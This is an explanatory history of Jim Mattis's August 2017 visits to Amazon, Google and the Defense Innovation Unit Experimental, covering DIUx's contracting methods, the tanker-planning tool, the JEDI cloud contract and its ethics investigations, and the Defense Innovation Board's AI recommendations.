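# Jim Mattis's 2017 outreach to Silicon Valley and the Defense Innovation Unit

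## Why did the Pentagon have an office in Silicon Valley?

In August 2017 the US secretary of defense, Jim Mattis, went to the West Coast to visit Amazon, Google and the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx), a small government office that bought commercial technology for the military. Mattis was a retired Marine Corps general who had commanded American forces in the Middle East. Donald Trump had put him in charge of the Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, that January.

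Mattis inherited DIUx from Ash Carter, Barack Obama's last defense secretary. Carter had opened it in 2015 because he thought the Pentagon was losing touch with the companies that now made the most important new technology.

### Where the research had gone

Carter, who trained as a physicist, recalled in the Department of Defense's *Remarks On Opening DIUx East and Announcing the Defense Innovation Board* that when he began his career, most important technology came from the United States, and the Pentagon paid for much of it. By 2016, far more of it was commercial, and companies all over the world produced it.

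On July 12, 2017, Raj Shah, who then ran DIUx, spoke to the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers that makes recommendations to the defense secretary but does not carry them out. Its first chair was Eric Schmidt of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Shah said that government had supplied 75% of all research and development in 1965 and now supplied around 20%, according to the board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2017).

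The second number is about right, but the first is too high. The National Science Foundation's statistics office (NCSES) publishes the official series, most recently in *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025). In 1965, federal R&D funding was 1.78% of GDP and total national R&D funding was 2.73%, so the federal share was about 65%. That share peaked at 67% in 1964 and has never reached three quarters since the series began in 1953. The same calculation gives 22% for 2017.

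According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Research and Development Funding and Performance* (2020), the long shift in research funding from government to business happened because business spending grew faster, not because federal spending fell (though federal funding did drop by about 17% after inflation between 2009 and 2016). The Pentagon was not short of research money either. Carter's last budget asked for $72 billion for research, which he said was more than double what Intel, Apple and Google together had spent the year before.

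The change mattered most in development, the stage where research becomes a product. In 2018 the federal government was still the largest funder of basic research, with about 42% of the total, while business paid for 85% of development. Companies had built cloud computing, machine learning and cheap drones for other customers, and a rival military could often buy them too. Chris Kirchhoff, one of DIUx's founding partners, said at a January 2019 panel that 96% of the technology in the electronic warfare systems on a Navy cruiser was available on the world commercial market (Council on Foreign Relations, *National Security and Silicon Valley*).

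### Why companies kept their distance

Many of those companies did not want the Pentagon as a customer, and large firms and start-ups had somewhat different reasons.

The large firms distrusted the Pentagon because of what Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked in 2013. His documents showed that the agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had intercepted data from Google, Facebook and others. It had tapped undersea cables to collect customers' data on its way to the companies' data centers. Executives felt deceived, since the government had claimed to be helping protect them from surveillance. They also worried that foreign customers would leave any company that seemed close to the US government. The commercial damage turned out smaller than many had feared, but the resentment lasted. WIRED's *DoD Head Ashton Carter Enlists Silicon Valley to Transform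 the Military* reported in 2015 that the research firm Forrester had cut its estimate of the cost to overseas business from $180 billion to $47 billion.

Start-ups cared less about Snowden. Jason Tama, a Coast Guard officer who spent a year interviewing founders, told WIRED that they saw the Pentagon as "a bad customer" that favored its established suppliers. Winning a contract took so long that a young company could run out of money first. David Sanger, the New York Times reporter who chaired the 2019 panel, said start-ups were told that the government pays small amounts, and pays them late. Kirchhoff agreed that getting the government to move at Silicon Valley's pace was the hardest part of the job. He also said that ethical arguments about military work had barely affected DIUx, apart from a couple of cases. He was describing his own office, but his account is plausible because a company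 that objected to military work could choose not to apply.

DIUx eventually responded to the start-ups' complaint by offering quicker contracts, but these probably couldn't have done much about the resentment at Google.

### A false start and a relaunch

Carter announced the office on April 23, 2015, in a lecture at Stanford University. He spoke of the chance to "rebuild bridges" and "renew trust," according to the Department of Defense's *Carter Seeks Tech-sector Partnerships for Innovation*. He was the first defense secretary to visit Silicon Valley in almost 20 years. DIUx opened that August at Moffett Field, an airfield in Mountain View a few miles from Google's headquarters.

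The first version of the office mostly made introductions. In eight months its staff met more than 500 entrepreneurs and firms and lined up nearly two dozen projects for funding. But the office had little money of its own and no quick way to sign deals. Defense News' *DIUx reports surge in pilot program funding* (2017) called this "a year of stagnation," and FedScoop reported criticism from lawmakers. Carter conceded shortcomings in how the unit dealt with companies and in its tools for getting their technology into the military.

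So Carter relaunched the unit in May 2016. His announcement, which the Belfer Center republished as *What's Next for DoD's First Start-Up*, called the new version DIUx 2.0. Shah, an F-16 pilot who had co-founded a technology company, replaced the founding director, George Duchak. Shah's partners included a former head of operations at Google's research lab. The unit would now report directly to Carter, who asked Congress for $30 million in new funding. DIUx opened an office in Boston in July and one in Austin, Texas, in September.

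### How DIUx bought things

The relaunched unit also had a new way of buying, based on other transaction authority, a legal power to sign agreements outside the normal federal procurement rules. Congress had let the Pentagon use this power for prototypes since the 1990s, but hardly anyone did. Bill Greenwalt, then the Senate Armed Services Committee's specialist on purchasing, told Federal News Network that the authority had been left to "atrophy away" and that only a few contracting officers still knew how to use it. DIUx built a simple public competition around the authority, which opened in June 2016.

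DIUx (2016) set out the procedure in a how-to guide for other Pentagon offices. The unit posted a military problem on its website in a few sentences of plain English, without detailed specifications. Any company could respond with a paper of up to five pages or a deck of up to fifteen slides, in which it described only itself and its technology. Evaluators asked whether the idea was relevant, workable and new, and whether the company was strong enough to deliver it. They did not rank entries against each other at this stage.

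The better entrants then came in to pitch, much as they would to an investor, with a rough cost and schedule. If the pitch went well, the company and the military unit with the problem wrote the work plan together. Ordinary defense buying works almost the other way around, with officials setting the requirements before companies bid to meet them. The two sides then negotiated terms, including who would own the intellectual property, and signed a pilot contract, which was a small, short agreement to test the product on the problem. An Army contracting office in New Jersey signed for the government because DIUx could not yet award such agreements itself.

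If the pilot succeeded, the Pentagon could award a production contract without holding another competition, and that contract could be worth far more than the pilot. Tanium, a California company, had received $12.7 million through DIUx for software to manage and secure military computers. In September 2017 it moved to a production contract worth up to $750 million, as Inside Defense (2017) reported, though the military did not have to spend that much.

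The unit aimed to sign a pilot contract within 60 to 90 days of a company's response, and at first it did. The first 12 awards, worth about $36 million, took 59 days on average, and the quickest took 31. By August 2017 the wait was roughly three months. It later grew to an average of 127 days in 2019 and 149 in 2020, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *2020 Annual Report*, which attributes the slowdown mainly to more projects and more proposals for each one.

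Even the slower figures compare well with the 18 months or more that DIUx (2017) gave for an award under the normal rules. But the same slide listed losing companies' inability to protest an award as one of the method's advantages. The guide also exempted officials from the usual test of whether a price was "fair and reasonable" and let them weigh price against speed. Protests and price tests exist to prevent favoritism and overcharging. The risk of going without them was modest for pilots of a few million dollars but considerably larger for a $750 million follow-on.

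### The tanker-planning software

DIUx's favorite example of what it could do came from the air operations center in Qatar that planned the air war over the Middle East. When members of the Defense Innovation Board visited in October 2016, four people there planned how 250 to 300 fighter aircraft would refuel in midair from 40 to 50 tankers. They moved information between a whiteboard and an Excel spreadsheet, taking two to four minutes for each aircraft's route. If every fighter needed one route, each day's plan would have taken between 8 and 20 hours of work.

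Shah passed the problem to Lt. Col. Enrique Oti, an Air Force officer at DIUx. Oti put six Air Force developers on it, three of whom wrote software only in their spare time. Pivotal Labs, a San Francisco company, helped build the tool and taught the team its working methods. The team talked to the planners in Qatar every day over Slack, a messaging service, and changed the software as they went. The tool went into use in April 2017 and cut planning time to minutes. Oti described the project at the Board's July 2017 meeting.

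Oti said the project had launched within 120 days and cost around $1.5 million. He estimated that it had paid for itself in seven days, because better routes meant fewer tanker flights and each flight cost about $200,000. That is roughly one flight saved per day. DIUx gave Breaking Defense a higher estimate, reported in *'DIU(X) Is Here To Stay'*, that the software would save $131 million a year in fuel and maintenance, or nearly two flights a day at Oti's cost per flight. The project's cost is also uncertain, since Marcelo (2017) reported in the Associated Press article *Experimental defense unit funds new tech but faces skeptics* that Pivotal's contract was worth $2.7 million.

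Even under the least favorable combination of these figures, the tool paid for itself within a few weeks. But both savings estimates came from people with a stake in the project. Oti also told the Board that before the tool existed there had been no way to calculate how much fuel the old method wasted, so any estimate of savings starts from a guess. Breaking Defense added that the team had delivered in 120 days what a $745 million Air Force program could not. The comparison is loose, because the larger program was meant to modernize the operations centers' systems as a whole, while the DIUx team had replaced one planning process.

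The tanker tool was ordinary software, not AI. Oti told the Board that the military took an average of 105 months, or nearly nine years, to deploy software. At the same meeting, Rob Mee of Pivotal Labs argued that the military would have to build software reliably and quickly before it could benefit from machine learning. Mee sold software services and so had a commercial interest in this argument. Still, it is hard to dispute, because a machine-learning system would be of little use if it arrived nine years late.

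### Thornberry's objection

By then DIUx was growing quickly. It had signed 25 agreements worth $48.4 million by the end of March 2017. Shah reported 37 pilots worth $71 million at the July meeting, and by August the unit claimed 45 worth $100 million. The military units that wanted the technology supplied four or five dollars for every dollar from DIUx. Three projects accounted for about a third of the spending: Tanium's software, a high-speed drone and a battlefield simulation from a video game company. The $100 million was about 0.14 percent of the Pentagon's research budget for one year.

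Mac Thornberry, the Texas Republican who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, agreed that the military had to keep up with commercial technology but doubted that this required a new office. In iNFOnews's version of the Associated Press story, he called DIUx "a good and important initiative" but did not want it to become a "gigantic bureaucracy." The Pentagon already had several offices for advanced technology, including the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which dates from the 1950s, and he asked what DIUx was doing that the others were not. Congress had given the unit $20 million to launch in 2016 and only $10 million the year after. For the following year, the Trump administration wanted about $30 million, and a House committee proposed to halve that.

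The Pentagon's leaders responded by giving DIUx more money and authority. Gen. Paul Selva, the country's second-highest military officer, told reporters in July that the unit was getting extra money because it was closing deals so quickly. On July 14 Robert Work, Carter's deputy, who had stayed on under Mattis, gave the unit new powers in one of his last acts in the job. It could now hire technical experts in as little as a day, set up joint research agreements with companies more freely, run prize competitions, host conferences and advertise. Mattis endorsed the unit on his August trip.

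DIUx had the stronger case on duplication. DARPA pays for research that may take many years to become useful, while DIUx looked for products that already existed, or nearly did, and tested them on a problem the military had now. Col. Michael McGinley, who ran the Boston-area office, called the two kinds of work "complementary." Thornberry also questioned how much DIUx added to what the military could do, and Selva's answer about fast deals did not settle that. In the summer of 2017, the tanker tool was in daily use but little else from DIUx was, and no pilot had reached production. Shah expected only about one in five pilots to do so.

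### Why AI was pressing that summer

AI was one of DIUx's five areas of work, along with information technology, drones, space and the life sciences, and the one in which the Pentagon most feared falling behind. Shah told the Board in July that AI, cheap sensors and autonomous machines could improve people's lives and also help bring about future wars. At the same meeting Schmidt suggested that the Pentagon run war games on the next twenty years of rivalry between the United States and China.

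Eight days later, China's government published a national plan for AI. Its targets were to match the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025, and make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. The plan also called for AI research to move freely between civilian and military use. That was difficult in the United States, because the strongest AI researchers worked for companies that could turn the Pentagon down.

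DIUx had meanwhile been studying Chinese investment in American start-ups. In a study that circulated in Washington in 2017 and was published in January 2018, Michael Brown and Pavneet Singh reported that Chinese investors were buying into young companies in AI, robotics and other fields with military uses. The US government could review foreign takeovers, but many of these investors took only small stakes, which generally escaped review. Brown and Singh worried that such stakes could give China an early look at technology the Pentagon had not yet learned how to buy. Mattis left for the West Coast about three weeks after the Chinese plan appeared.

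## What did Mattis do and say on the August 2017 trip?

The trip lasted three days, from Wednesday, August 9, to Friday, August 11, 2017. Mattis spent Wednesday afternoon at a submarine base and began the technology visits on Thursday. Several news reports called it a two-day tour because they counted only the technology visits.

Mattis made the trip during a nuclear crisis with North Korea, which Trump had threatened with "fire and fury" that week. On the flight to Seattle, Mattis told reporters that the United States wanted to use diplomacy but had military options ready, according to Air Force Magazine's *Mattis*. When a reporter at DIUx in California asked what he would do if North Korea attacked, he declined to reveal any plans in advance, according to NBC Bay Area's *‘We're Ready:' Defense Sec. Says on Readiness Against Attack From NKorea*.

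### The itinerary

Cronk (2017), in *Defense Secretary Plans West Coast Trip*, gave the Pentagon's schedule two days before the trip. The trip began at Naval Base Kitsap, across Puget Sound from Seattle, where Mattis toured the USS Kentucky, a submarine that carries nuclear missiles, and took questions from its crew. One sailor asked whether the country would keep all three parts of its nuclear force: submarines, bombers and land-based missiles. Mattis said he thought so but had to wait for a review to finish, according to The War Zone's *Here’s What SecDef Mattis Thinks About Retaining All Three Legs*. His crude compliment to the crew also made headlines, including *Mattis Tells Sailors* (2017).

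On Thursday he went to Amazon's headquarters in Seattle to see Jeff Bezos, the company's founder and chief executive. A plan to swear Bezos in as a member of the Defense Innovation Board during the visit had just fallen through. GeekWire reported that day that Bezos had posted a photograph of them together on Twitter, but that neither side had disclosed what they discussed. Mattis then flew to Mountain View for his first official visit to DIUx, where he met Raj Shah and held a press conference.

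He spent half of Friday at Google with its co-founder Sergey Brin and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and returned to Washington the same day.

Apple was not on the published schedule. But in an April 2020 report on a later cloud contract, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, listed Apple's leaders among the people Mattis met. According to The Intercept, one of his advisers had helped arrange a meeting with Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive. The day of that meeting and what the two men discussed are unclear.

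### What he said about DIUx

Reporters on the plane pressed Mattis on whether he would keep DIUx, which the Obama administration had created. He said he embraced it "enthusiastically" and credited Carter with foresight for setting it up. He also said, "I want to see results," and asked what the Pentagon was getting out of the office. In the same answer, which Breaking Defense published, he said he was not questioning the mission.

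By Thursday evening, Mattis had "no doubt" that DIUx would survive and "grow in its influence and its impact" on the Pentagon, according to FedScoop's *Secretary Mattis ready to ‘enthusiastically embrace’ DIUx* (2017). He added that Shah was working regularly with Patrick Shanahan, the new deputy secretary of defense, and would have direct access to Mattis himself. DIUx said in a press release that it was "here to stay."

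Mattis had endorsed the unit before he arrived, so the visit can't have been much of a test. In his published remarks, he did not name a DIUx project that had impressed him or respond to Thornberry's complaint about duplication. But his support offered protection to DIUx, which had depended heavily on Carter's personal backing. Companies considering working with it now knew that Carter's successor, serving under a Republican president, did not plan to close it.

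Mattis also gave a longer-term reason for his support. In Cronk's *Defense Department’s Innovation Initiative Remains Top Priority, Mattis Says* (2017), he said he owed it to "the secretary of defense after next" to preserve the competitive edge the country had when he was young. He thought the Pentagon's structure made this harder because one organization had to keep today's troops supplied and look 20 years ahead. Congress had ordered the Pentagon to reorganize that work, and Mattis said he had reviewed the plan critically and then "embraced it 100 percent."

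### What he said about AI

Mattis's public comments on AI were a few sentences he gave to WIRED at DIUx, which the trade site ExecutiveGov repeated. He said AI had "got to be better integrated" by the Pentagon, because he saw "many of the greatest advances" in private industry on the West Coast. He promised that the military would get better at integrating AI.

Mattis did not name a program or a budget, or say which military tasks he had in mind. WIRED suggested that the extra money the White House wanted for DIUx might speed up AI projects, but Mattis did not commit to this. The Pentagon had started a major AI effort that spring, Project Maven, which uses AI to identify objects in drone footage, but Mattis does not seem to have mentioned it in public.

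The official account of Friday's meeting was no more detailed. According to the Department of Defense's *Secretary of Defense Jim Mattis visits Google Headquarters*, Mattis and Google's leaders discussed how the Pentagon could best use advances in AI, cloud computing and cybersecurity. He told them that the Pentagon must "continue to be a smart user of commercial technology" and innovate at "the speed of relevancy." The word "continue" overstated the Pentagon's record, given what he had said about AI the day before. The statement expressed hope for more talks but announced no agreement with Google.

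No published account describes Mattis discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike, or the risks of AI. This is notable because DIUx was then developing software to help American forces hit "pop-up" targets, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Air Force Magazine.

Mattis was open about the purpose of working with the tech industry. SOFREP's *James Mattis visits Silicon Valley* quotes him as saying in Mountain View that the teamwork would "make our military more lethal." He said this months before Google employees protested against their company's part in Project Maven.

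### Recruiting and the strain with the industry

According to the inspector general's chronology, the meetings with Amazon, DIUx, Google and Apple were about how the Pentagon could get better at "recruiting and retaining young talent." Mattis did not say this in public. When he spoke publicly about personnel, he praised those already serving. At DIUx, he said the military was made up entirely of volunteers who "look past the hot political rhetoric," and that their varied backgrounds prepared them to learn from Silicon Valley.

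VOA's *US Defense Secretary Mattis Begins Tech Outreach with Amazon Visit* pointed out that the Trump administration was at odds with technology companies over immigration, privacy and net neutrality. But Mattis praised the industry's "energy" and "intellectual rigor" and called its entrepreneurs vital to national defense, according to a Reuters report carried by The Star.

Mattis knew Silicon Valley better than most defense secretaries had. After leaving the Marines in 2013, he had been a fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution and lived in the area for three years. He had also sat on the board of Theranos, a blood-testing start-up whose founder was later convicted of fraud.

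### How Mattis came around to the cloud

The trip's best-documented effect was on cloud computing, which means storing data and running software in large shared data centers instead of on an organization's own machines. This also mattered for AI, because machine-learning systems need a lot of data and computing power, and the Pentagon's data was scattered across systems that often could not exchange it.

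Mattis had "deep reservations" about moving the whole department to the cloud before the trip but returned convinced that much of its data had to go to a commercial provider, according to Defense One's *Google is Pursuing the Pentagon’s Giant Cloud Contract Quietly*. The article relied on one current and one former senior defense official, both anonymous. They said Google's leaders described the company's own move to the cloud, which took several years, and how it was helping Google's AI research. According to the officials, Brin was especially eager to show what Google was learning, but it was not quite a sales pitch.

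The dates suggest that Google mattered less than this account implies. After Mattis met Bezos on Thursday, an aide emailed Sally Donnelly, the adviser who had helped arrange the trip: "Boss did say he's '99.9% there' in terms of going to cloud." If Mattis said this on Thursday, he had almost made up his mind before he met Google's leaders on Friday.

The email does not show that Bezos changed Mattis's mind either, since Mattis may already have been mostly persuaded about the cloud when he landed in Seattle. He told the inspector general that since December 2016 he had been asking the CIA and private companies how to secure the Pentagon's data. From his first day in office he had received reports of cyberattacks and stolen secrets. The CIA, which had already moved classified information to a cloud, was "adamant" that this had made it much more secure. Mattis said he began to think the cloud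 might be the answer but "stayed skeptical" because he was no expert.

Teresa Carlson, an Amazon vice president who worked on its cloud business, provided some independent support for his doubts. She met Mattis at a dinner in London on March 31, 2017, and recalled him saying that he could not imagine the Pentagon moving to the cloud, because of possible security problems. Mattis did not remember anyone mentioning the cloud that evening. If Carlson's memory is right, he changed his mind within about the next four months, and the trip probably settled a question he was already close to deciding.

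The CIA's advice was not entirely separate from Amazon's influence. Amazon had built the CIA's cloud, so when the CIA vouched for the cloud, it was also vouching for Amazon's work. Defense One described Amazon as the only cloud provider that had already won business with the intelligence agencies.

On Saturday, August 12, just after returning home, Mattis told Shanahan to develop a strategy for "protecting information" across the department. Shanahan responded on September 13 with a memo, "Accelerating Enterprise Cloud Adoption," which set up a group of senior officials to run the move to commercial cloud services.

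### JEDI

The memo led to the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, or JEDI, a planned single cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Mattis left Shanahan to run it. Officials cited by Defense One said Mattis did not care which company won but wanted a secure system that could get information to troops in combat and would not take too long to build.

The decision to choose a single winner angered other companies. Witnesses told the inspector general that either Shanahan or Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, had made the final decision. Oracle and IBM also complained that the technical requirements were too strict for fair competition. Draft rules from March 2018, for example, required the winner to handle top-secret data. Amazon could already do this, but any other winner would have nine months to qualify.

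Google pursued the JEDI contract quietly because it feared its employees' reaction. The main contenders were eventually Amazon and Microsoft, and the Pentagon surprised many people by choosing Microsoft. Amazon sued, arguing that Trump had unfairly tilted the decision against it. In July 2021 the Pentagon abandoned JEDI, saying that its data and AI work now needed several suppliers.

### The complaints about Amazon

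By then the inspector general had investigated complaints that Mattis himself had favored Amazon. The complainants alleged that he had a business relationship with Amazon and with C5 Capital, an investment firm with ties to Amazon, and that private dinners with Amazon executives had given the company an advantage.

Mattis said he had never taken a fee from C5 or had any arrangement with Amazon. Between 2014 and 2016 he had worked with C5's chief executive, André Pienaar, on a project to build hospitals for wounded British troops. C5 had paid for his flights and hotels. Pienaar was also at the London dinner with Carlson. A Pentagon ethics lawyer had approved the dinner and its guest list in advance.

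The inspector general did not substantiate the allegations against Mattis. It also cleared Donnelly, who had closer connections. She had been a consultant to C5 and had owned a consulting firm with Pienaar whose clients included Amazon. She sold him her share in January 2017, before joining the Pentagon. The Intercept reported that she received a $390,000 payment from the sale that March, the month of the London dinner, and that she did not disclose it until after she left the government. Her lawyer said she had played no role in any government contract.

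The inspector general argued, among other things, that the August trip had also given Amazon's rivals access to Mattis. This is true of Google but not of Microsoft, which is a short drive from Amazon's headquarters but does not appear on the itinerary. Microsoft requested a meeting in December and saw Mattis on January 8, 2018. Nine days later he had dinner with Bezos and Carlson in Washington. When Oracle asked to see him that February, he was unavailable, and its executives met Shanahan and Lord instead. Amazon had more of Mattis's time than its competitors did, though this alone does not show that he did anything for the company in return.

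In July 2021 the New York Times and The Intercept published emails that the inspector general had gathered but left out of the report. In one, the aide who had written about "99.9%" said that the larger meeting at Amazon, which followed a private talk between Mattis and Bezos, had turned into a "sales pitch" for Amazon's cloud business. Mattis had been gracious, but the aide "didn't get a good vibe out of it." In another, from April 2017, Donnelly responded to a proposed call with Bezos by describing him as "the genius of our age." She later told investigators that this was probably too flippant for an official email.

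Interviews with Donnelly and a colleague brought to light a third exchange, from August 14, three days after the trip. Shanahan asked how "the Microsofts of the world" fitted in. Someone whose name the Pentagon blacked out replied that Microsoft was a generation behind Amazon and Google in machine learning, though ahead in virtual and augmented reality. It is not clear that this had anything to do with JEDI, which did not yet exist, but it shows that officials were already comparing Microsoft's AI with that of the two companies Mattis had just visited.

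The inspector general's office stood by its findings. The emails it omitted damage its report more than they damage Mattis, because they show Amazon making a sales pitch and his staff admiring Bezos, but don't show Mattis steering a contract. The report still should have included them, especially the aide's message describing the sales pitch at the meeting, since it quoted the same aide's message about "99.9%".

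## What did the Defense Innovation Board advise on AI?

The Defense Innovation Board had been advising the Pentagon for about a year when Mattis traveled to the West Coast in August 2017. The board held its last public meeting before his trip at DIUx on July 12, four weeks before he went there. Some of its members worked for companies he would visit.

### Who sat on the Board

Carter announced most of the members in the summer of 2016. His picks from the technology industry were Bezos, Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn, Marne Levine of Instagram and Milo Medin, a Google vice president. He also chose Michael McQuade, who ran science and technology at United Technologies, a large defense contractor, and Jennifer Pahlka, who had founded Code for America, a nonprofit that works on government technology. Other members were a retired admiral and several academics and writers, including the psychologist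 Adam Grant, the Caltech engineer Richard Murray and the biographer Walter Isaacson.

Carter asked them to find private-sector practices that the military could copy. According to the Department of Defense, his example was "Hack the Pentagon," a program that invited outside hackers to look for flaws in the department's networks, as several technology companies already did with their own.

The Board was a federal advisory committee, a type of outside panel that a 1972 law regulates. It met in public every quarter, and 113 people came to the July 2017 session. Limiting it to advice made sense because members kept their outside jobs, and the power to make decisions would have let executives at possible suppliers choose what the Pentagon bought.

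### The AI center

The Defense Innovation Board's AI proposal was Recommendation 5. In the Board's July minutes, McQuade also calls it number 4, but number 4 on the Board's own list is a proposal on the security of weapons software.

Recommendation 5 of the Defense Innovation Board's *Recommendations* (2017) called for a Pentagon center for AI and machine learning. The Board compared the situation to the arrival of nuclear weapons, and later of precision munitions and stealth. The center would coordinate research across the department, help turn it into prototypes, and make sure troops kept getting upgraded versions. It would also give outside researchers controlled access to military data unavailable elsewhere, which the Board hoped would attract partners.

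The nuclear comparison conveyed how important the Board thought AI was, but it was a poor guide to organizing the work. The government had built the bomb in its own laboratories, while companies already led in AI. The Board suggested the nuclear weapons laboratories as one model, but it partly recognized this difference, adding that many advances in AI were coming from open-source projects and virtual research networks.

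The same document acknowledged that much of the public associated AI with "killer robots." It advised the Pentagon to look at what outside groups were doing, including OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and the Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Google and three other companies had launched in 2016. It proposed no limits on military AI.

### The data vote and Medin's argument

In July the Board voted on one recommendation, number 12, on data, and passed it unanimously. In January it had suggested a single new system to store all or most of the Pentagon's data, according to its *Fact Sheet on Recommendations for the Public Meeting on January 9, 2017* (2017). The July version was more flexible. The most ambitious option was a new data agency with a budget of $500 million to $1 billion a year, at least 16 times what the Trump administration wanted for DIUx. A cheaper option was to connect existing databases.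 The simplest was to apply machine learning to data that one office had already labeled.

Medin argued that delay would do permanent damage. Machine-learning systems learn from examples, known as training data. He said the military lost some future capability whenever it failed to collect the data from a returning fighter plane or destroyer. Although the Pentagon could buy better computers later, it could not go back and record an old mission. According to the Board's written recommendation, planes and submarines picked up enormous amounts of information about targets, crews and equipment, and the military almost never captured it.

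Medin's argument is convincing for rare events, such as a first encounter with a new enemy radar, but weaker for routine flights, because there will be more of them. Medin himself wanted the Pentagon to identify the most useful data and give it priority. Schmidt went further and said the Pentagon should store every piece of data, since people could find a use for it later. That would cost more and give spies more to steal, though the Board hoped encryption and access controls would help.

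Grant warned that, in his experience, organizations that became more data-driven often favored whatever was easy to measure. Murray agreed and gave the example of special forces soldiers who took paper notes on their conversations with local people. The notes went into a file, and the next unit never learned what was in them.

### Keeping people who understood software

In Recommendation 2, the Board advised making computer science a core military skill, with its own career track like those for doctors and lawyers. It had found that some service members trained for about two years in a technical field and then worked in it for only two or three years.

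Pahlka put much of the blame on the Defense Officer Personnel Management Act of 1980. The law gave officers one route to higher rank and authority, which made it very hard to spend a career in a technical specialty without being rotated into other work. She described a colonel who was making progress on software buying but was ending their own career by staying in the job. Schmidt had met a young officer with extensive training in Russian cyber warfare who was about to move to unrelated work. Grant found it "terrifying" that people in critical jobs left with little or no chance to train their replacements.

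The Board was also considering recruiting technical specialists from companies for tours of six months to a year, as the White House had done with its Presidential Innovation Fellows. Pahlka said this would require faster hiring and fewer obstacles to joining and leaving government. Grant suggested a "two-plus-two" program, in which an engineer would spend two years at the Pentagon and then two at a technology company. He did not expect the Pentagon to keep every talented engineer for a whole career.

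These programs could have brought in skills quickly, but six months is a short time in a department that deployed software so slowly. They also would not have helped Pahlka's colonel, because only Congress could change the promotion law.

Moving people between companies and the Pentagon also creates conflicts of interest. Deap Ubhi, a Pentagon employee who had worked at Amazon, worked on JEDI while discussing a return to Amazon, according to *How Amazon and Silicon Valley Seduced the Pentagon* (Bandler, Tsui and Burke, 2019), an investigation by ProPublica and Fortune. A contracting officer referred his conduct to the inspector general but concluded that it had not corrupted the purchase.

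The Defense Innovation Board was still working on the hiring problem in March 2020. Congress had by then allowed the defense secretary to appoint an official to recruit and manage digital engineers, and the Board issued a report on how the job might work.

### What the Pentagon did first

The Department of Defense said Carter accepted three of the Board's ideas in October 2016: the AI center, the computer science proposal and a chief innovation officer. The innovation officer proposal attracted the most attention, Federal News Network reported. The officer would have coordinated the Pentagon's scattered innovation efforts and promoted new ways of working.

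Mattis kept the Board but left the proposal for an innovation officer to his deputy, who was to consider it as part of a wider reorganization. The proposal for an AI center made more progress. Joshua Marcuse, the Board's executive director, said in July 2017 that the deputy secretary had asked the Board for a more detailed plan.

Marcuse also said that some members of "the Board's teams" had joined the executive steering group of Project Maven, which he called the Pentagon's largest investment so far in computer vision and similar technology. He did not name them. They were still advisers, but serving on the steering group brought them much closer to a working project than quarterly public meetings did. Google later won a $17 million subcontract on Maven.

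### Schmidt's warning about China

Schmidt also advised Mattis in private, telling him at a Pentagon lunch in June 2017 that Google's lead over China in AI had shrunk from five years to six months. "Mr. Secretary, they're at your heels," he said, according to three people who knew about the conversation. He urged Mattis to act immediately and recommended changes that included cloud computing. Bandler and colleagues present his advice as part of the background to the August trip.

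Schmidt was right that China was advancing quickly, but his figures deserve some skepticism. A lead in AI is hard to measure in months, and he chaired a company that sold cloud services. The Chinese government's target of catching up by 2020 suggests its officials thought they were more than six months behind.

### The Bezos ceremony

Carter had announced Bezos as a member in July 2016, but a year later Bezos still had not taken the oath. Pentagon staff arranged for Mattis to administer it at Amazon's headquarters.

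Roma Laster, a former Marine, was the Pentagon official responsible for ensuring that Board members followed ethics rules. On August 8, 2017, she warned Mattis's chief of staff that Bezos had never completed the background check for a security clearance and that defense secretaries did not normally hold swearing-in events. Other officials feared that Mattis would seem to be doing Bezos a favor, which could anger Trump, who disliked Bezos mainly because he owned The Washington Post. The Pentagon canceled the ceremony a few hours beforehand, though Mattis still met Bezos.

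Amazon said it had received word that Bezos did not need a clearance, and that it had provided all the information requested.

### The dispute over conflicts of interest

Laster's main dispute was with Schmidt. Three Board members worked directly or indirectly for Google, and two for United Technologies. Mattis had allowed the Board to travel anywhere in the department and talk to anyone about all but the most secret programs. Members could therefore learn what the Pentagon needed in meetings that their companies' competitors could not attend.

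At one briefing, Schmidt asked which company provided the cloud service for a data project. When he heard it was Amazon, he asked whether the staff had considered other providers. Laster recorded the exchange as a "point of concern."

She then asked for guidance on how to apply Mattis's travel order. According to a grievance she later filed, Schmidt threatened to go over her head to Mattis, and her boss told her never to speak to Schmidt again. The Pentagon removed her from her role with the Board in November 2017 and denied the grievance. A former official told Bandler and colleagues that she lost the role for insisting that members follow the rules.

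The Pentagon replied that Schmidt's privileges were "no more and no less" than they had been under Carter. Dana White, Mattis's former press secretary, said members needed full access to do their work and that Mattis had insisted on it. Schmidt declined an interview, and Google would not comment on the record. A person close to the Board said Schmidt had not known Google was involved in Maven. One of the Board's supporters in Silicon Valley saw the dispute as a bureaucracy using rules to slow change.

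White had a point about access, since a Board visit to Qatar had led to the tanker-planning software. The investigation does not show that Schmidt won any business for Google, which dropped out of the JEDI competition. But Board members could have had the same access with an ethics official watching them. Neither answer explains why Laster was removed.

The Board's advice also helped the industry as a whole, even if it did not favor one company. In Recommendation 10, the Board told the Pentagon to adopt cloud computing and named Amazon and Google among the companies it could measure its costs against. This was probably good advice, because the Pentagon's computing had fallen far behind, but members' employers stood to profit from it.

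### What became of the AI center

On June 27, 2018, the Pentagon set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Congress supported it in that year's defense law, so the Board was not solely responsible for it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), the center coordinated AI projects that cost more than $15 million a year. Its early work included disaster relief and predicting when equipment would need maintenance. The center focused on putting AI into use, so it was less like a nuclear weapons laboratory than the Board had proposed.

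The center closed in 2022 after the Pentagon combined it with Maven and several other data and software teams to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, DefenseScoop reported. The new office reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the Pentagon moved it under the head of research and engineering. Jack Shanahan, the original center's first director, said the move signaled to the military that AI "isn't a priority." He may have been right about the office's standing, but the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy still called for an "AI first" fighting force.

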